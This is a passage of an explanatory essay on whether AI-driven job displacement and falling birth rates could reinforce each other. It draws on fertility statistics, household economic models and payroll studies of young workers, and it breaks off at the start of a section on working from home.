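# AI Job Displacement and Birth Rates: Could Each Drive the Other?

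## Birth rates, job displacement and how one could affect the other

Artificial intelligence can now do some of the work that people are paid to do, and people in most countries are having too few children to replace themselves. Economists and demographers have mostly studied these changes separately, but each could affect the other. A person who loses a job, or never gets a first one, may put off having children or decide against it. A country with fewer children will eventually have fewer workers, which gives its firms a reason to automate.

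Generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, code or images on request, came into wide use only in late 2022. Researchers have not had enough time since then to observe how many children a generation has. Most of what they know about work and births comes from earlier disruptions, such as factory closures and the arrival of industrial robots.

### How demographers count births

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at a single year's birth rates for each age. It combines the rates of women of different ages, so it doesn't describe any actual woman's life. *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026), the provisional count from the US National Center for Health Statistics, gives the number of births per 1,000 women in each five-year age group. In 2025 there were 11.7 at ages 15–19, 52.2 at 20–24, 85.6 at 25–29,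 96.2 at 30–34, 55.1 at 35–39, 12.8 at 40–44, and 1.2 at younger and older ages combined. These add up to 314.8. A woman spends five years in each group, so 1,000 women passing through all of them would have 1,574 children, or 1.57 each. The same calculation for 2024 gives 1.60.

Replacement level is the total fertility rate at which each generation just replaces itself without migration. In rich countries it is about 2.1. It is above two because slightly more boys than girls are born and a few girls die before reaching childbearing age.

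Completed fertility is the number of children that women born in a given year have had by the end of their childbearing years. It can stay the same while the yearly rate falls. For example, if a country has 1,000 women at every age, and each has one child at 25 and another at 30, there are 2,000 births a year and both measures are 2.0. Suppose women then start to delay their first child until 26. A tenth of the women who turn 25 in the first year wait, two tenths in the second, and so on until all of them wait in the tenth. In the first year, 900 women have a first child at 25 and 1,000 have a second at 30, so the yearly rate is 1.9. In the second year, 800 have a first child at 25, the 100 who waited have theirs at 26, and 1,000 women have a second child, so the rate is still 1.9. It stays at 1.9 through the tenth year and then returns to 2.0. Completed fertility remains 2.0 throughout because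 every woman still has two children.

In *New Cohort Fertility Forecasts for the Developed World*, Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng estimated that women born in 1975 in 37 developed countries would have an average of 1.8 children over their lifetimes, well above what yearly birth rates had suggested. They concluded that the fall in yearly rates up to the time of the study came largely from later childbearing.

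The explanation that women are only having children later has since weakened. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) reports that completed fertility has not recovered where it has fallen low. In the United States, researchers at the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College compared women born in successive five-year periods. At each age, the younger groups had fallen further behind the older ones in the number of children they had, by gaps too large to make up easily in their remaining childbearing years. In the latest US figures, birth rates fell between 2024 and 2025 in every age group under 30 and rose among women in their thirties, which could mean that women are having the same number of children later or that fewer of the younger women will ever have children.

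The effect of job losses depends greatly on whether births are postponed or forgone entirely. A woman who loses her job at 30 and has her baby at 33 instead of 31 changes the birth statistics for two years but hardly changes the size of the next generation.

### Where fertility stands

The American rate of 1.57 is down from the 2.12 that Kearney and Levine (2022) give for 2007, the last year before the long decline. South Korea's rate is far lower, at 0.799 in 2025 according to KOSIS, the country's official statistics portal. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) reported that the rate had risen by 0.05 over the year and that the number of births was the highest since 2021.

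The European Union's fertility rate was 1.34 in 2024, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. That was the lowest since the series began in 2001. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat: Bulgaria had EU's highest fertility rate in 2024* reports that national rates ranged from 1.01 in Malta to 1.72 in Bulgaria.

The firmest official figure for China is the number of births. RTÉ (2026) reported 7.92 million in 2025, down 17% in one year, or 5.63 births per 1,000 people. The per-1,000 rate counts the whole population, so it does not convert directly into a total fertility rate. As recently as 2019 there were 14.7 million births, according to *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

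The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) put the global fertility rate at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 around 1990. In the central projection of the 2024 edition, which is still the UN's latest, world population peaks at about 10.3 billion in 2084. According to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), the global fertility rate will not drop below 2.1 until around 2050.

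In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick (2026) write that humanity is "likely below replacement fertility" as of 2026, for the first time in history. Fernández-Villaverde explains in The Spectator's *The global fertility crisis is already here* why he puts the worldwide replacement level at 2.21 children per woman. Women must have about 2.08 children to have one daughter, and only about 94% of girls survive to childbearing age, so he divides 2.08 by 0.94. The two economists also found that 37 countries had recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected for them, a shortfall of 9.3%, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Correcting for such gaps, they expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, almost three decades earlier and 1.3 billion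 lower than the UN projects.

World fertility is very close to the replacement level of about 2.2 children per woman. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports a UN figure of about 2.23 for 2026 and the economists' own estimate of at most 2.19. A difference of a hundredth or two is smaller than the likely error in any world total, since many poor countries do not register all births. Fernández-Villaverde had earlier dated the fall below replacement to 2023, in an interview with Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. Whether it happened in 2023 or happens in 2030 makes little practical difference, but the gap of 1.3 billion people does matter, and much of it depends on what happens in countries where fertility is already low.

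Forecasters disagree about whether very low fertility rates will recover. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares the UN's projections with those of the Global Burden of Disease study, a large health research project, and a new machine-learning model. All three show the average rate across 130 countries and territories falling until 2038. But of the 44 populations with rates below 1.5 children per woman in 2023, the UN projects that nine will return to at least 1.5 by 2038, while the machine-learning model projects that none will. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect only a small rebound as the shift to later childbearing ends, but they add that "all of this could change with AI or shifts in population composition."

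Even a country with fertility far below replacement can keep growing for decades, because the large generations born earlier are still having children and have not yet grown old. Japan's fertility fell below replacement in 1974. According to *Replacement Fertility* (2024), deaths first exceeded births there in 2005, and the population began to shrink in 2012. Immigration can delay the decline further.

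### Displacement and exposure

Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the chance of getting one, because a machine or program does the work. A firm that stops recruiting trainees for this reason displaces people without dismissing anyone, and the people it turns away are mostly at the age when they would be settling down.

Exposure measures how much of the work in a job, industry or region a technology could do or has begun to do. Researchers often estimate it by listing an occupation's tasks and judging whether AI could do each one or speed it up. A job with a high score will not necessarily disappear, and demand for workers who do it may even rise.

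An accounting firm that prepares 1,000 tax returns a year at four hours each needs 4,000 hours of work. If a program cuts the time per return to two hours and the number of returns stays the same, the firm needs only 2,000 hours and half its staff. If the firm lowers its price and 2,500 returns come in, it needs 5,000 hours and has to hire. At 2,000 returns, it needs the same hours as before. The outcome therefore depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price, which no exposure score measures. Workers in the same office may also be affected differently. A program that drafts what trainees used to draft may make senior accountants more valuable and trainees less valuable, and the evidence so far on AI and young workers is mixed.

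### Why a job loss pulls in two directions

Economists began to treat the number of children as a choice under limited means with a 1960 paper by Gary Becker, from which Matthias Doepke and colleagues date the field in their review for the *Handbook of Family Economics*. Becker and others later added the cost of parents' time. A simple version of the model needs one line. Let *w* be a parent's hourly wage, *T* the hours that the parent could work, and *v* the household's other income, such as a partner's pay. Each of *n* children takes *p* dollars in goods and *t* hours of the parent's time, and *c* is spending on everything else. Then:

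*c* + (*p* + *wt*)*n* = *wT* + *v*

The right-hand side is the most the household could earn. The bracket on the left is the full price of a child, which includes the opportunity cost *wt*, the earnings the parent gives up. A fuller version would add lost promotions and rusty skills. The income effect is the change in the number of children people have because they are richer or poorer. In this model, people want more children as they get richer. If *v* falls, the household is poorer and a child costs as much as before, so it has fewer children. If *w* falls, the household is poorer, but a child is also cheaper.

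Suppose a mother earns $30 an hour and expects a child to take 3,000 hours out of her working life. The child costs her $90,000 in lost pay, in addition to expenses such as food and clothes. If AI takes over most of her occupation and the best job she can find pays $15 an hour, the lost pay drops to $45,000. But her pay for a full-time year of 2,000 hours also drops, from $60,000 to $30,000. Theory alone cannot show whether the lower cost or the lower income matters more. Higher wages need not lead to more children for the same reason, because they raise both what parents can afford and the pay they lose for each hour at home.

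The effect of a job loss on births depends on which parent loses the job and how long the loss lasts. If a father who does little of the childcare loses his job, the main effect is lower household income, because the mother would still give up the same wages to care for a baby. If the mother loses hers, household income also falls, but she gives up less pay by caring for a child. A woman who expects to be back at her old salary within a year gives up little by having a baby now, and her lifetime income has barely changed, whereas a woman whose profession has permanently shrunk faces lower income for decades.

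Parents cannot undo the decision to have a child, so people who are unsure of their future pay may wait. Exposure to AI could therefore affect births even among people who still have their jobs. Economists have since extended the model well beyond wages and prices. For instance, the review by Hannusch and Yum (2026) covers parenting norms and labor market institutions.

### A possible loop

If displacement affects births, the effect could come back around to displacement. The chain has four steps.

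Displacement first changes the number of births, which could rise or fall depending on the two forces above. That changes the size of the workforce about 20 years later. Apart from migration, this second effect can be calculated almost entirely from the number of births. Chinese children born in 2019 will reach 16, the start of China's official working age, in 2035. Those born in 2025, who number little more than half as many, will reach it in 2041.

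In the third step, the workforce affects automation. When workers are scarce, wages rise and firms have more reason to develop or adopt labor-saving technology, which is known as induced automation. But a smaller population also buys less, which gives firms less reason to invest. Finally, automation affects displacement, although it does not always displace workers, because a robot may fill a job for which no one applied.

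Job displacement could lower births, and if the resulting shortage of workers sped up automation, more people would lose their jobs. Displacement could instead raise births, because people would give up less income by staying home, and the larger workforce would then slow further displacement. Either feedback could be strong or weak. Each would take at least two decades to play out, and during that time AI will also change for reasons unrelated to birth rates.

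### Three views of AI's effect on births

The first view is that AI will lower birth rates, because young adults who cannot find steady work will delay marriage and children, and some will never have either. The second is that AI will make it easier to have children by making families richer and giving parents more time. The third is that something other than jobs has been driving birth rates down, so AI's effect on employment will matter little in either direction.

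These views differ on questions that researchers can at least partly test. One is whether people who lose their jobs have fewer children or only have them later, and whether it matters if the man or the woman was laid off. Another is whether the same income without a job has the same effect on births. A household supported by the state or by investments may still lack whatever it is about steady work that leads people to marry and start a family. If fertility has fallen about as much where jobs were plentiful as where they were scarce, the first two views explain less of the decline than their supporters think.

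## The case that AI job losses will lower birth rates

People who expect AI to depress birth rates mostly worry about its effect on people starting their careers. If firms give AI the work they used to give beginners, they will hire fewer beginners. Young adults will then take longer to earn enough for a home of their own, and fewer of them will marry or move in with a partner. Those who do have children will start later. Some who wait will never have a child, because their relationship ends or they become too old to conceive.

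Only some of the people affected at each step are affected at the next. In an invented example, 200 of every 1,000 young women fail to get the kind of first job they trained for. As a result, 80 of the 200 put off living with a partner for several years, and 20 of those 80 end up childless when they would otherwise have had two children each. The 1,000 women then have 40 fewer children, which lowers completed fertility by 0.04 children per woman. Even a severe shortage of first jobs could therefore have a small effect on births unless it also changes the plans of people who do have work.

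Liang Jianzhang, executive chairman of the travel company Trip.com and a professor at Peking University, applied the argument to China in Caixin's *How AI Is Squeezing Young People's Family Plans* (2025). He cited a study of nearly 285,000 American companies by the Harvard researchers Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger. In companies that adopted generative AI, the number of junior employees fell by a relative 7.7% over six quarters, while promotion rates for existing juniors rose. Liang also pointed to how long young Chinese people now stay in education. Nanjing University's incoming class of 2025 had 4,113 undergraduates and 9,222 graduate students. People who stay at university because they can't find a job start earning years later, although graduate enrollment can grow for many other reasons.

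In *Why China's AI automation push is a risky social experiment*, Yale sociologist Emma Zang (2026) writes that China is using AI and robots to make up for a shortage of workers, and that it accounted for more than half of the robots installed worldwide in 2024. She thinks this may be eroding stable jobs for young people and could entrench low fertility unless wages, housing and childcare improve. In *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?*, Zang explains how China can have both a shortage of workers and unemployed graduates. Low- and mid-skilled jobs go unfilled while educated young people compete for scarce office work, and automation removes many of the jobs that new graduates used to take. She names insecure jobs as one of several barriers to having children in China, along with expensive housing and the expectation that women will do most of the caregiving.

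### Work, status and marriage

Grant Martsolf and the social scientist Brad Wilcox centered their argument on marriage. They wrote in Compact in 2025 that "men’s work remains immensely important in determining who gets and stays married." They cited a Harvard study in which a couple's risk of divorce was 33% higher if the husband was unemployed but no higher if the wife was. They also cited research on American factory job losses and expect AI and other automation to do similar harm to working-class families.

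In a separate report, Martsolf and Wilcox compared the jobs of college-educated and working-class men. Differences in pay, stability and benefits accounted for almost 80% of the gap between the two groups' marriage rates, according to Chris Bullivant of the Institute for Family Studies, which published the report. Better jobs might close less of the gap than that, because some of the qualities that help a man keep a good job may also help him find a wife. The divorce figure covers only couples who were already married, and most people now looking for a first job are unmarried.

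In *How Might AI Affect Your Status?*, the sociologist Alice Evans (2025) describes prestigious jobs and desirable partners as "badges of success". She writes that automation and globalization have already reduced working-class men's earnings and romantic appeal, and thinks graduates could be next. In one possible future she imagines, AI cuts graduates' wages in law, finance and marketing just as AI companions begin to compete with real partners.

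Daniel Hess, a researcher who campaigns for higher birth rates, quotes her scenario in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* He concludes that "the odds are that AI will hurt rather than help birthrates," though he adds that the question is not settled. Part of his argument draws on earlier inventions such as television and the smartphone and has little to do with jobs. On jobs, he writes that higher pay for men tends to raise fertility, while higher pay for women tends to lower it. Recent technology has cut factory jobs, held mostly by men, while health care jobs, held mostly by women, have grown. If AI also hurts men more than women, he expects fewer births.

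### The cost of preparing a child for work

AI could also make children more expensive. In Caixin's *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust* (2026), Liang argues that parents will spend heavily on education so that their children can compete for the remaining jobs. In the earlier budget equation, this raises *p*, the cost of goods for each child. Suppose a couple can spend $120,000 on education and think each child needs $60,000, so they can afford two children. If they decide each child needs $100,000, they can afford only one, even if neither parent has lost a job or taken a pay cut.

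Subhash Kak, a professor at Oklahoma State University, fears that no amount of education will be enough to secure a job. Mind Matters' *If AI Takes Too Many Jobs, Could the Birth Rate Plummet?* reports his prediction that people will hesitate to have children who are likely to be unemployed.

Parents could also respond by spending less on education. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that schools teach, an expensive degree may look like a poor investment. Liang's argument requires parents to believe that good jobs will still exist and that education will still determine who gets them.

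### Adserà's four channels

*Artificial intelligence and fertility* (Adserà, 2025) is the most careful account of how AI might affect births. Alícia Adserà, of Princeton, mainly asks whether AI will widen the fertility gaps between richer and poorer people and between more and less educated people over the next 20 years. She describes four channels and finds the direction of several effects hard to predict.

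The loss of routine, middle-skilled jobs has already lowered fertility, she writes, particularly among people with the least secure incomes. In some disadvantaged groups, a rise in teenage births partly offset this decline, but teenage births have since fallen so far that she doubts this would happen again. AI's effect depends largely on whether it replaces workers or makes them more productive, and women could be both more at risk and more likely to gain. AI can make schedules more flexible, but it can also help employers monitor their staff, and workers who become more productive may end up working longer hours, which would leave parents with less time.

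AI might give some of that time back at home. Adserà cites a survey in which 65 AI researchers in Japan and the UK estimated how much unpaid domestic work could be automated within ten years. On average, they estimated 44% of the time spent on housework but only 28% of the time spent on care, which suggests that parents would get less help with their children than with chores.

Her second channel is reproductive medicine. Clinics use AI to choose embryos and to adjust the drugs that stimulate the ovaries. If this raises success rates, governments may pay for more treatment, or wealthy couples may get most of the benefit. The third is dating. Since 2013, online platforms have been the most common way for American couples to meet, and Adserà argues that their algorithms make people more likely to pair off with someone of similar education. That would put two secure incomes in some households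 and none in others. The fourth is social media, whose feeds influence when people think they should have children and how much they think a child costs.

Only the first of these depends on job losses. Adserà leaves open whether the four will replace the older causes of unequal fertility or add to them, and she does not forecast the total number of births.

### What payroll records show about young workers

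All of these arguments except Kak's depend heavily on AI making it harder for young people to start a career. Fortune (2026) reported that entry-level positions in professional services had fallen 29% since January 2024, but high interest rates or a slow economy could also make firms hire fewer beginners.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for a pattern more specific to AI. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

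Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both started at 100, they would now be at 89 and 110, so the researchers say that young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no such gap, and among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the more exposed jobs grew by about 10%. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

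The exposed jobs made up more than half of employment at ages 22 to 25. If they had kept pace, total employment at those ages would have grown by about 10%, but it fell by 2%. About one young worker in nine is therefore missing from these payrolls, roughly half the share in the invented example above. Some of the missing workers will have found jobs at other firms.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Dismissals and resignations did not rise faster in exposed jobs. Most of those affected were probably never hired for these jobs, so they would not appear in layoff studies, which are the most informative about how job loss affects births.

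Base pay hardly changed, so for young women who do get one of these jobs, AI has not yet reduced the earnings they would give up to have children, as a pay cut would.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The difference between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when they account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. They suggest that AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case 18 points is the better figure, or that something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. A return to normal after unusually fast growth in 2020 could also explain part of the decline in exposed occupations, but these occupations were back at their earlier position by November 2022 and have kept falling since.

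The pattern is also much weaker in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Both sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services, but they differ on education, health care and public administration. There is therefore good evidence that young people are losing ground in exposed office jobs, but the 19% figure may not hold for the whole country.

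### Why other studies find little effect

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) compared occupations more and less exposed to generative AI before and after it spread. They found no statistically significant change in job openings or in the rate at which people lost or left their jobs. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out anything close to mass displacement.

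Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, also found little difference in job losses, but unemployed people from occupations and industries with high AI exposure and adoption had become less likely to find work, compared with other unemployed people. They estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that AI has raised the long-run unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, and they see recent signs of recovery.

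These findings conflict less than they seem to. All three teams looked for a wave of layoffs, and none found one. Hartley and colleagues counted job openings and separations for workers of all ages. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so their exclusion from some office jobs could barely change an average across all ages. It may affect births much more, because these workers have most of their childbearing years ahead of them.

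### How far exposure scores can be trusted

All these comparisons require deciding which jobs are exposed, and many researchers now use a language model to judge each task. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading models the same tasks and instructions. One model's average exposure score was 3.6 times another's, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

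Estimates of AI's effect on workers based on the scores varied in size by a factor of 2.4 depending on the model. In a comparison of counties, one set of scores gave a statistically significant negative effect and another gave a positive effect that was not significant.

This is a smaller problem for the payroll study, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure measures and got similar results. They also used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Young workers' employment declined in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task for them, but not in those where people mostly used it to help with their own work.

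It is a larger problem for research on births, because much of the earlier work on jobs and families compares regions. Anyone who does the same for AI will need an exposure score for each county. In the same birth data, births could then appear to fall or rise with exposure, depending on which model produced the scores.

### Whether men or women lose the work

Martsolf, Wilcox and Hess are most concerned about men, but so far generative AI seems to threaten women's jobs at least as much. *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues, 2025) covers six countries, and in most of them a larger share of women than of men worked in exposed occupations. Among people in jobs that AI was more likely to replace, low-paid women were especially likely to leave the workforce. In the ADP records, women's jobs were more exposed than men's at every age, and employment fell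 more steeply for young women than for young men. The ADP sample overrepresents exposed jobs, especially among women, so it may exaggerate the difference.

If marriage depends on men's work, as Martsolf and Wilcox believe, a technology that mainly displaces women should harm it less than factory closures did. The budget model gives another reason to expect a weaker effect, because a woman without a job gives up less pay when she has a child.

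That reasoning fits a woman who already has a partner and a home better than a 23-year-old who has neither. Many women want to establish themselves at work before they have children, so a woman who can't find a first job may wait longer. FBK's *Stable employment encourages the decision to become a parent* (2026) describes Olga Gorodetskaya's study of Italian academics. She found that job stability strongly influenced the decision to have a child among both men and women, and that women spent longer than men in insecure posts. Academics are unusual, though, because many know roughly when they might get a permanent job and can plan around it.

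The fear of losing a job may also affect births differently from the loss itself. Uncertainty leads people to wait, and *Robots Jobs and Optimal Fertility Timing* points to a second cause of delay: a woman who expects her pay to fall has a reason to work now and have a baby later, when taking time off will cost her less. Once she has lost the job, that reason is gone. Births could therefore fall while people worry about AI and partly recover once the job losses happen, provided that those affected are still young enough and have partners.

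### Worry about AI and plans for children

Fear of job loss is already much more common than job loss itself. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, American workers saw, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 25% among those who used it at work and 18% among those who didn't, though more than half of the non-users put the risk below 5%. In a 2024 survey by the New York Fed, American workers gave themselves a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason within a year.

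A United Nations Population Fund survey of 14,000 adults also found that one in five expected to have fewer children than they wanted, according to Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults suggests people aren't simply choosing smaller* (2026). The reasons included cost, insecure work and fear of the future.

In the Washington Examiner's *AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026), the family policy advocate Adrienne Schweer combines survey findings on AI and on having children. Deutsche Bank researchers found that 24% of workers under 35 were deeply concerned about losing their jobs to AI, against 10% of those over 55. In the American Family Survey, 43% of people who were having few or no children gave lack of money as the main reason. But the two surveys covered different people and different questions. Workers who fear AI may be having as many children as they otherwise would, and people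 who say they lack money may be worried about rent rather than AI.

Demographers have begun to mention AI too. In Swissinfo's *Swiss birth rate hits all-time low as new challenge looms*, the Finnish demographer Anna Rotkirch says that "everyone is putting off having their first child" and that there will be consequences if AI hurts young middle-class adults financially. Laura Bernardi of the University of Lausanne considers AI one of many risks, including housing costs, that reinforce each other. The article also notes that birth figures show no sudden drop because of AI. They were already declining steadily in most countries.

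### Evidence that would settle the matter

No published study appears to link exposure to generative AI with marriages, births or plans to have children, and no survey appears to have asked people directly whether AI is a reason they are waiting to have children. The case that AI will lower birth rates currently rests on evidence about jobs, separate evidence about families, and the assumption that job losses from AI will affect families as earlier employment shocks did.

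Research on remote work suggests a way to test this. Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *Work from Home and Fertility*, asked American workers how gaining or losing the chance to work from home would change the number of children they planned to have. Women aged 20 to 39 said they would plan an average of 0.15 more children if they gained it and 0.10 fewer if they lost it. To study actual births, the researchers grouped women by occupation and state and measured how much the share of job advertisements offering remote work had risen in each group since before the pandemic. A rise of 10 percentage points went with a 4.5% rise in the yearly birth rate among women who were 25 to 40 in 2019.

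Researchers could repeat both steps with AI exposure in place of remote work. They would have to separate the effects of the two, because jobs that people can do from home also tend to be exposed to AI. If remote work raises births in the same occupations where AI lowers them, researchers who ignored remote work could find no effect from AI.

Grouping women by occupation would still miss anyone who never got a first job. Researchers could instead group people by field of study and graduation date, which are known even for those who have never worked. Where national registers link education, earnings, marriages and births, researchers could compare people who graduated shortly before generative AI arrived with those who graduated shortly after, in more and less exposed fields, separately for men and women. They should fix the exposure scores in advance, using several models to produce them.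 To separate the effect of fear from that of actual job loss, they could show a random half of a survey's participants the latest evidence on AI and jobs, then ask everyone how many children they plan to have and when.

Results on marriages and first births could come within a few years. The workers who were 22 to 25 in June 2026 will reach their early thirties, when American women now have the highest birth rate, in the first half of the 2030s. It won't be clear how many of the births they postponed never happened until they reach 45, in the second half of the 2040s.

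## The case that AI will make it easier to have children

Many people have fewer children than they would like because they lack money, time or a job that fits around a family. Those who expect AI to raise birth rates think it could make households richer by increasing economic output, take over housework and some childcare, and let more people choose where and when they work. These gains can affect births only if they reach people who are still young enough to have children.

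### Growth and the incomes at which fertility rises

Pethokoukis (2024), in *Reversing the global fertility collapse*, argues that AI could make people so much richer that they choose to work less, and that they might spend some of the extra time and money on larger families. As evidence, he points out that the rich now seem to have more children than the poor. He doubts that child allowances or flexible working could raise birth rates nearly as much.

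In recent American census surveys, the number of children falls as household income rises to about $200,000 a year, then rises with income above that. One explanation is that extra money matters less to people who already have plenty of it. A lawyer who can afford a large house gives up a lot of pay by taking a year off for a third child, but may hardly miss the money. If that is right, economic growth could eventually lift most households to incomes at which people want more children.

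Households would first have to pass through the income range in which fertility falls as income rises. A household earning $80,000 today would need 46 years to reach $200,000 if its income grew by 2% a year after inflation, but only 19 years at 5%. The argument therefore depends on AI greatly speeding up growth.

The argument also assumes that rich households have more children because of their high incomes. But these households are more likely to include a married couple, and marriage raises both household income and the number of children. Rich couples can also outbid others for houses near good schools. If that is why they have larger families, making everyone richer would only raise the price of those houses.

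Growth has not reduced working hours as much as economists once hoped. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would need to work only about 15 hours a week by 2030. Pethokoukis notes that Keynes was roughly right about incomes, since American output per person has grown more than sixfold. But full-time workers still work far more than 15 hours a week. People took part of the gain as retirement, which comes too late to help them have children. The think tank Autonomy estimated that AI could let 28% of British workers move to a 32-hour week without losing pay, but employers would have to give them the gain as time off.

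### Yango's model of AI and births

When wages rise, parents also lose more pay by looking after a child. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, weighs this loss against the gain in income, using a model in which wages, profits and interest rates all respond to AI.

The model has two generations, workers and retirees. Workers decide how much to spend, how much to save for retirement and how many children to have. Each child takes a fixed fraction of a worker's time. Workers also own the firms and receive the profits as dividends.

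Firms produce goods with labor, ordinary capital such as buildings, and AI capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can replace labor with AI. Yango sets it at 2, which means that if AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, firms use about 2% more AI for each hour of labor. A 10% increase in AI capital raises output per hour by 1.38%, which pushes wages up, but AI also does some of the work that workers used to do, which pushes wages down by 1.03%. Overall, wages rise by 0.35%.

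If σ is above about 3.03, the second effect is larger and wages fall. This threshold is 1 divided by ordinary capital's share of production, which Yango puts at 0.33. Yango places σ well below the threshold because published estimates of how easily capital replaces labor range from 0.4 to 1.3. But those estimates mostly describe older kinds of capital, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. A program that can do a whole job is a much closer substitute for a worker than a building or a lathe is. Other economists have modeled automation as a perfect substitute for labor, which would put σ far above the threshold.

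Yango then simulates a temporary 1% improvement in AI. Output rises by about 0.11% and wages by about 0.027%, while fertility ends up "only marginally higher". Yango attributes the rise in fertility to higher wages, which make workers richer. This slightly outweighs the extra pay they lose when they take time to raise children.

### Why higher wages cancel out

The model's own equations give a different explanation. Let *w* be what a worker would earn by working full time, *d* the worker's dividends, *n* the number of children and *κ* the fraction of working time that each child takes. The worker earns *w*(1 − *κn*) and gives up *κw* for each child. Let *γ* be the chance of surviving into retirement, and *β* the weight the worker gives to the future compared with the present. Yango assumes that people maximize

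log(spending now) + log(*n*) + *βγ* log(spending in retirement)

With logarithms, people divide their resources in fixed proportions, according to the number in front of each term. Those numbers are 1, 1 and *βγ*, so children receive a share of 1/(2 + *βγ*). The resources are *w* + *d*, which is what the worker would have without giving up any time for children. Therefore:

*κwn* = (*w* + *d*) / (2 + *βγ*)

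Dividing both sides by *κw* gives the number of children:

*n* = (1 + *d*/*w*) / (*κ*(2 + *βγ*))

If workers have no dividends, *d*/*w* is zero and the wage drops out of the equation. Doubling wages doubles both what they can afford and the price of a child. If they have dividends, raising the wage while dividends stay the same lowers *n*. Fertility rises only when dividends grow faster than wages, and an appendix to the paper states an equivalent condition.

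Yango sets *β* at 0.96, *γ* at 0.93 and *κ* at 0.1949, so *n* is about 1.77 × (1 + *d*/*w*). If dividends rise from 10% to 20% of full-time wages, *n* rises by about 9%, from 1.95 to 2.13.

That is roughly a thousand times the effect in the simulation, because the simulated improvement in AI hardly changes *d*/*w*. Profits in the model are a tenth of output, so they grow at the same rate as output. When output rises by 0.11% and wages by 0.027%, dividends rise only about 0.08% relative to wages, from 12.76% to 12.77% of full-time wages. This raises *n* by about 0.01%, or 0.0002 children per household.

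The model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Yango describes *n* = 2 as two children per household, but each household in the model is replaced by *n* new ones, so the workforce doubles every generation. Capital also wears out at 8% or 12% per period. Those are typical yearly rates, but a period in the model represents a whole stage of life.

The paper is also unclear about what happens above the threshold, where AI lowers wages. In one passage the effect on fertility turns negative, and in another it only fades. According to the formula, fertility would rise if wages fell and dividends held up, because parents would lose less pay by having a child and would still have their dividends. Fertility would fall only if dividends fell faster than wages.

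Wages cancel out completely only because children in this model cost nothing but time. Suppose each child also needs goods costing *p*, as in the earlier budget equation. The price of a child is then *p* + *κw*, and a worker without dividends has

*n* = 1 / ((2 + *βγ*)(*κ* + *p*/*w*))

Higher wages now raise fertility, as long as they grow faster than the cost of goods. If *p* starts at 5% of full-time wages and stays the same while wages double, *n* rises by about 11%. AI could help by making food, clothes and other goods cheaper. But some of the largest expenses, such as daycare, pay mostly for other people's time, so they tend to rise with wages. If Liang is right that AI will make parents spend more on education, *p* could even grow faster than wages.

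### If young workers do not own the firms

In Yango's model, people of working age receive all the dividends, but in reality older people own much of the stock market. If retirees received all the dividends, *d* would be zero for workers and *n* would be 1.77 instead of 2. Better AI would then have no effect on births, whether it raised or lowered wages.

If ownership is concentrated among a few young workers, there would probably be fewer births than the formula predicts. Suppose dividends average 10% of wages but all go to a tenth of young workers, who each receive as much in dividends as they could earn by working full time. The formula predicts 3.55 children for each of these owners and 1.77 for everyone else. The average is 1.95, the same as if everyone had an equal share, but few rich couples want twice as many children as their neighbors.

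The model also assumes that everyone can work as many hours as they like at the going wage. Because it has no unemployment, it can't be used to test the argument that AI will lower births by keeping young people from finding a first job.

In this model, people who expect to live longer save more for retirement and have fewer children. Changes in life expectancy account for 99.9% of the variation in fertility in the simulations, and AI accounts for 0.1%. If AI improved medicine enough to raise the chance of reaching retirement from 93% to 98%, the formula implies that *n* would fall by about 1.6%, with wages and dividends unchanged.

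### Working from home

More flexible jobs could help parents even if their pay stayed the same. The clearest evidence is about working from home, which Davis and colleagues studied using the American survey and the comparison of occupations described earlier.

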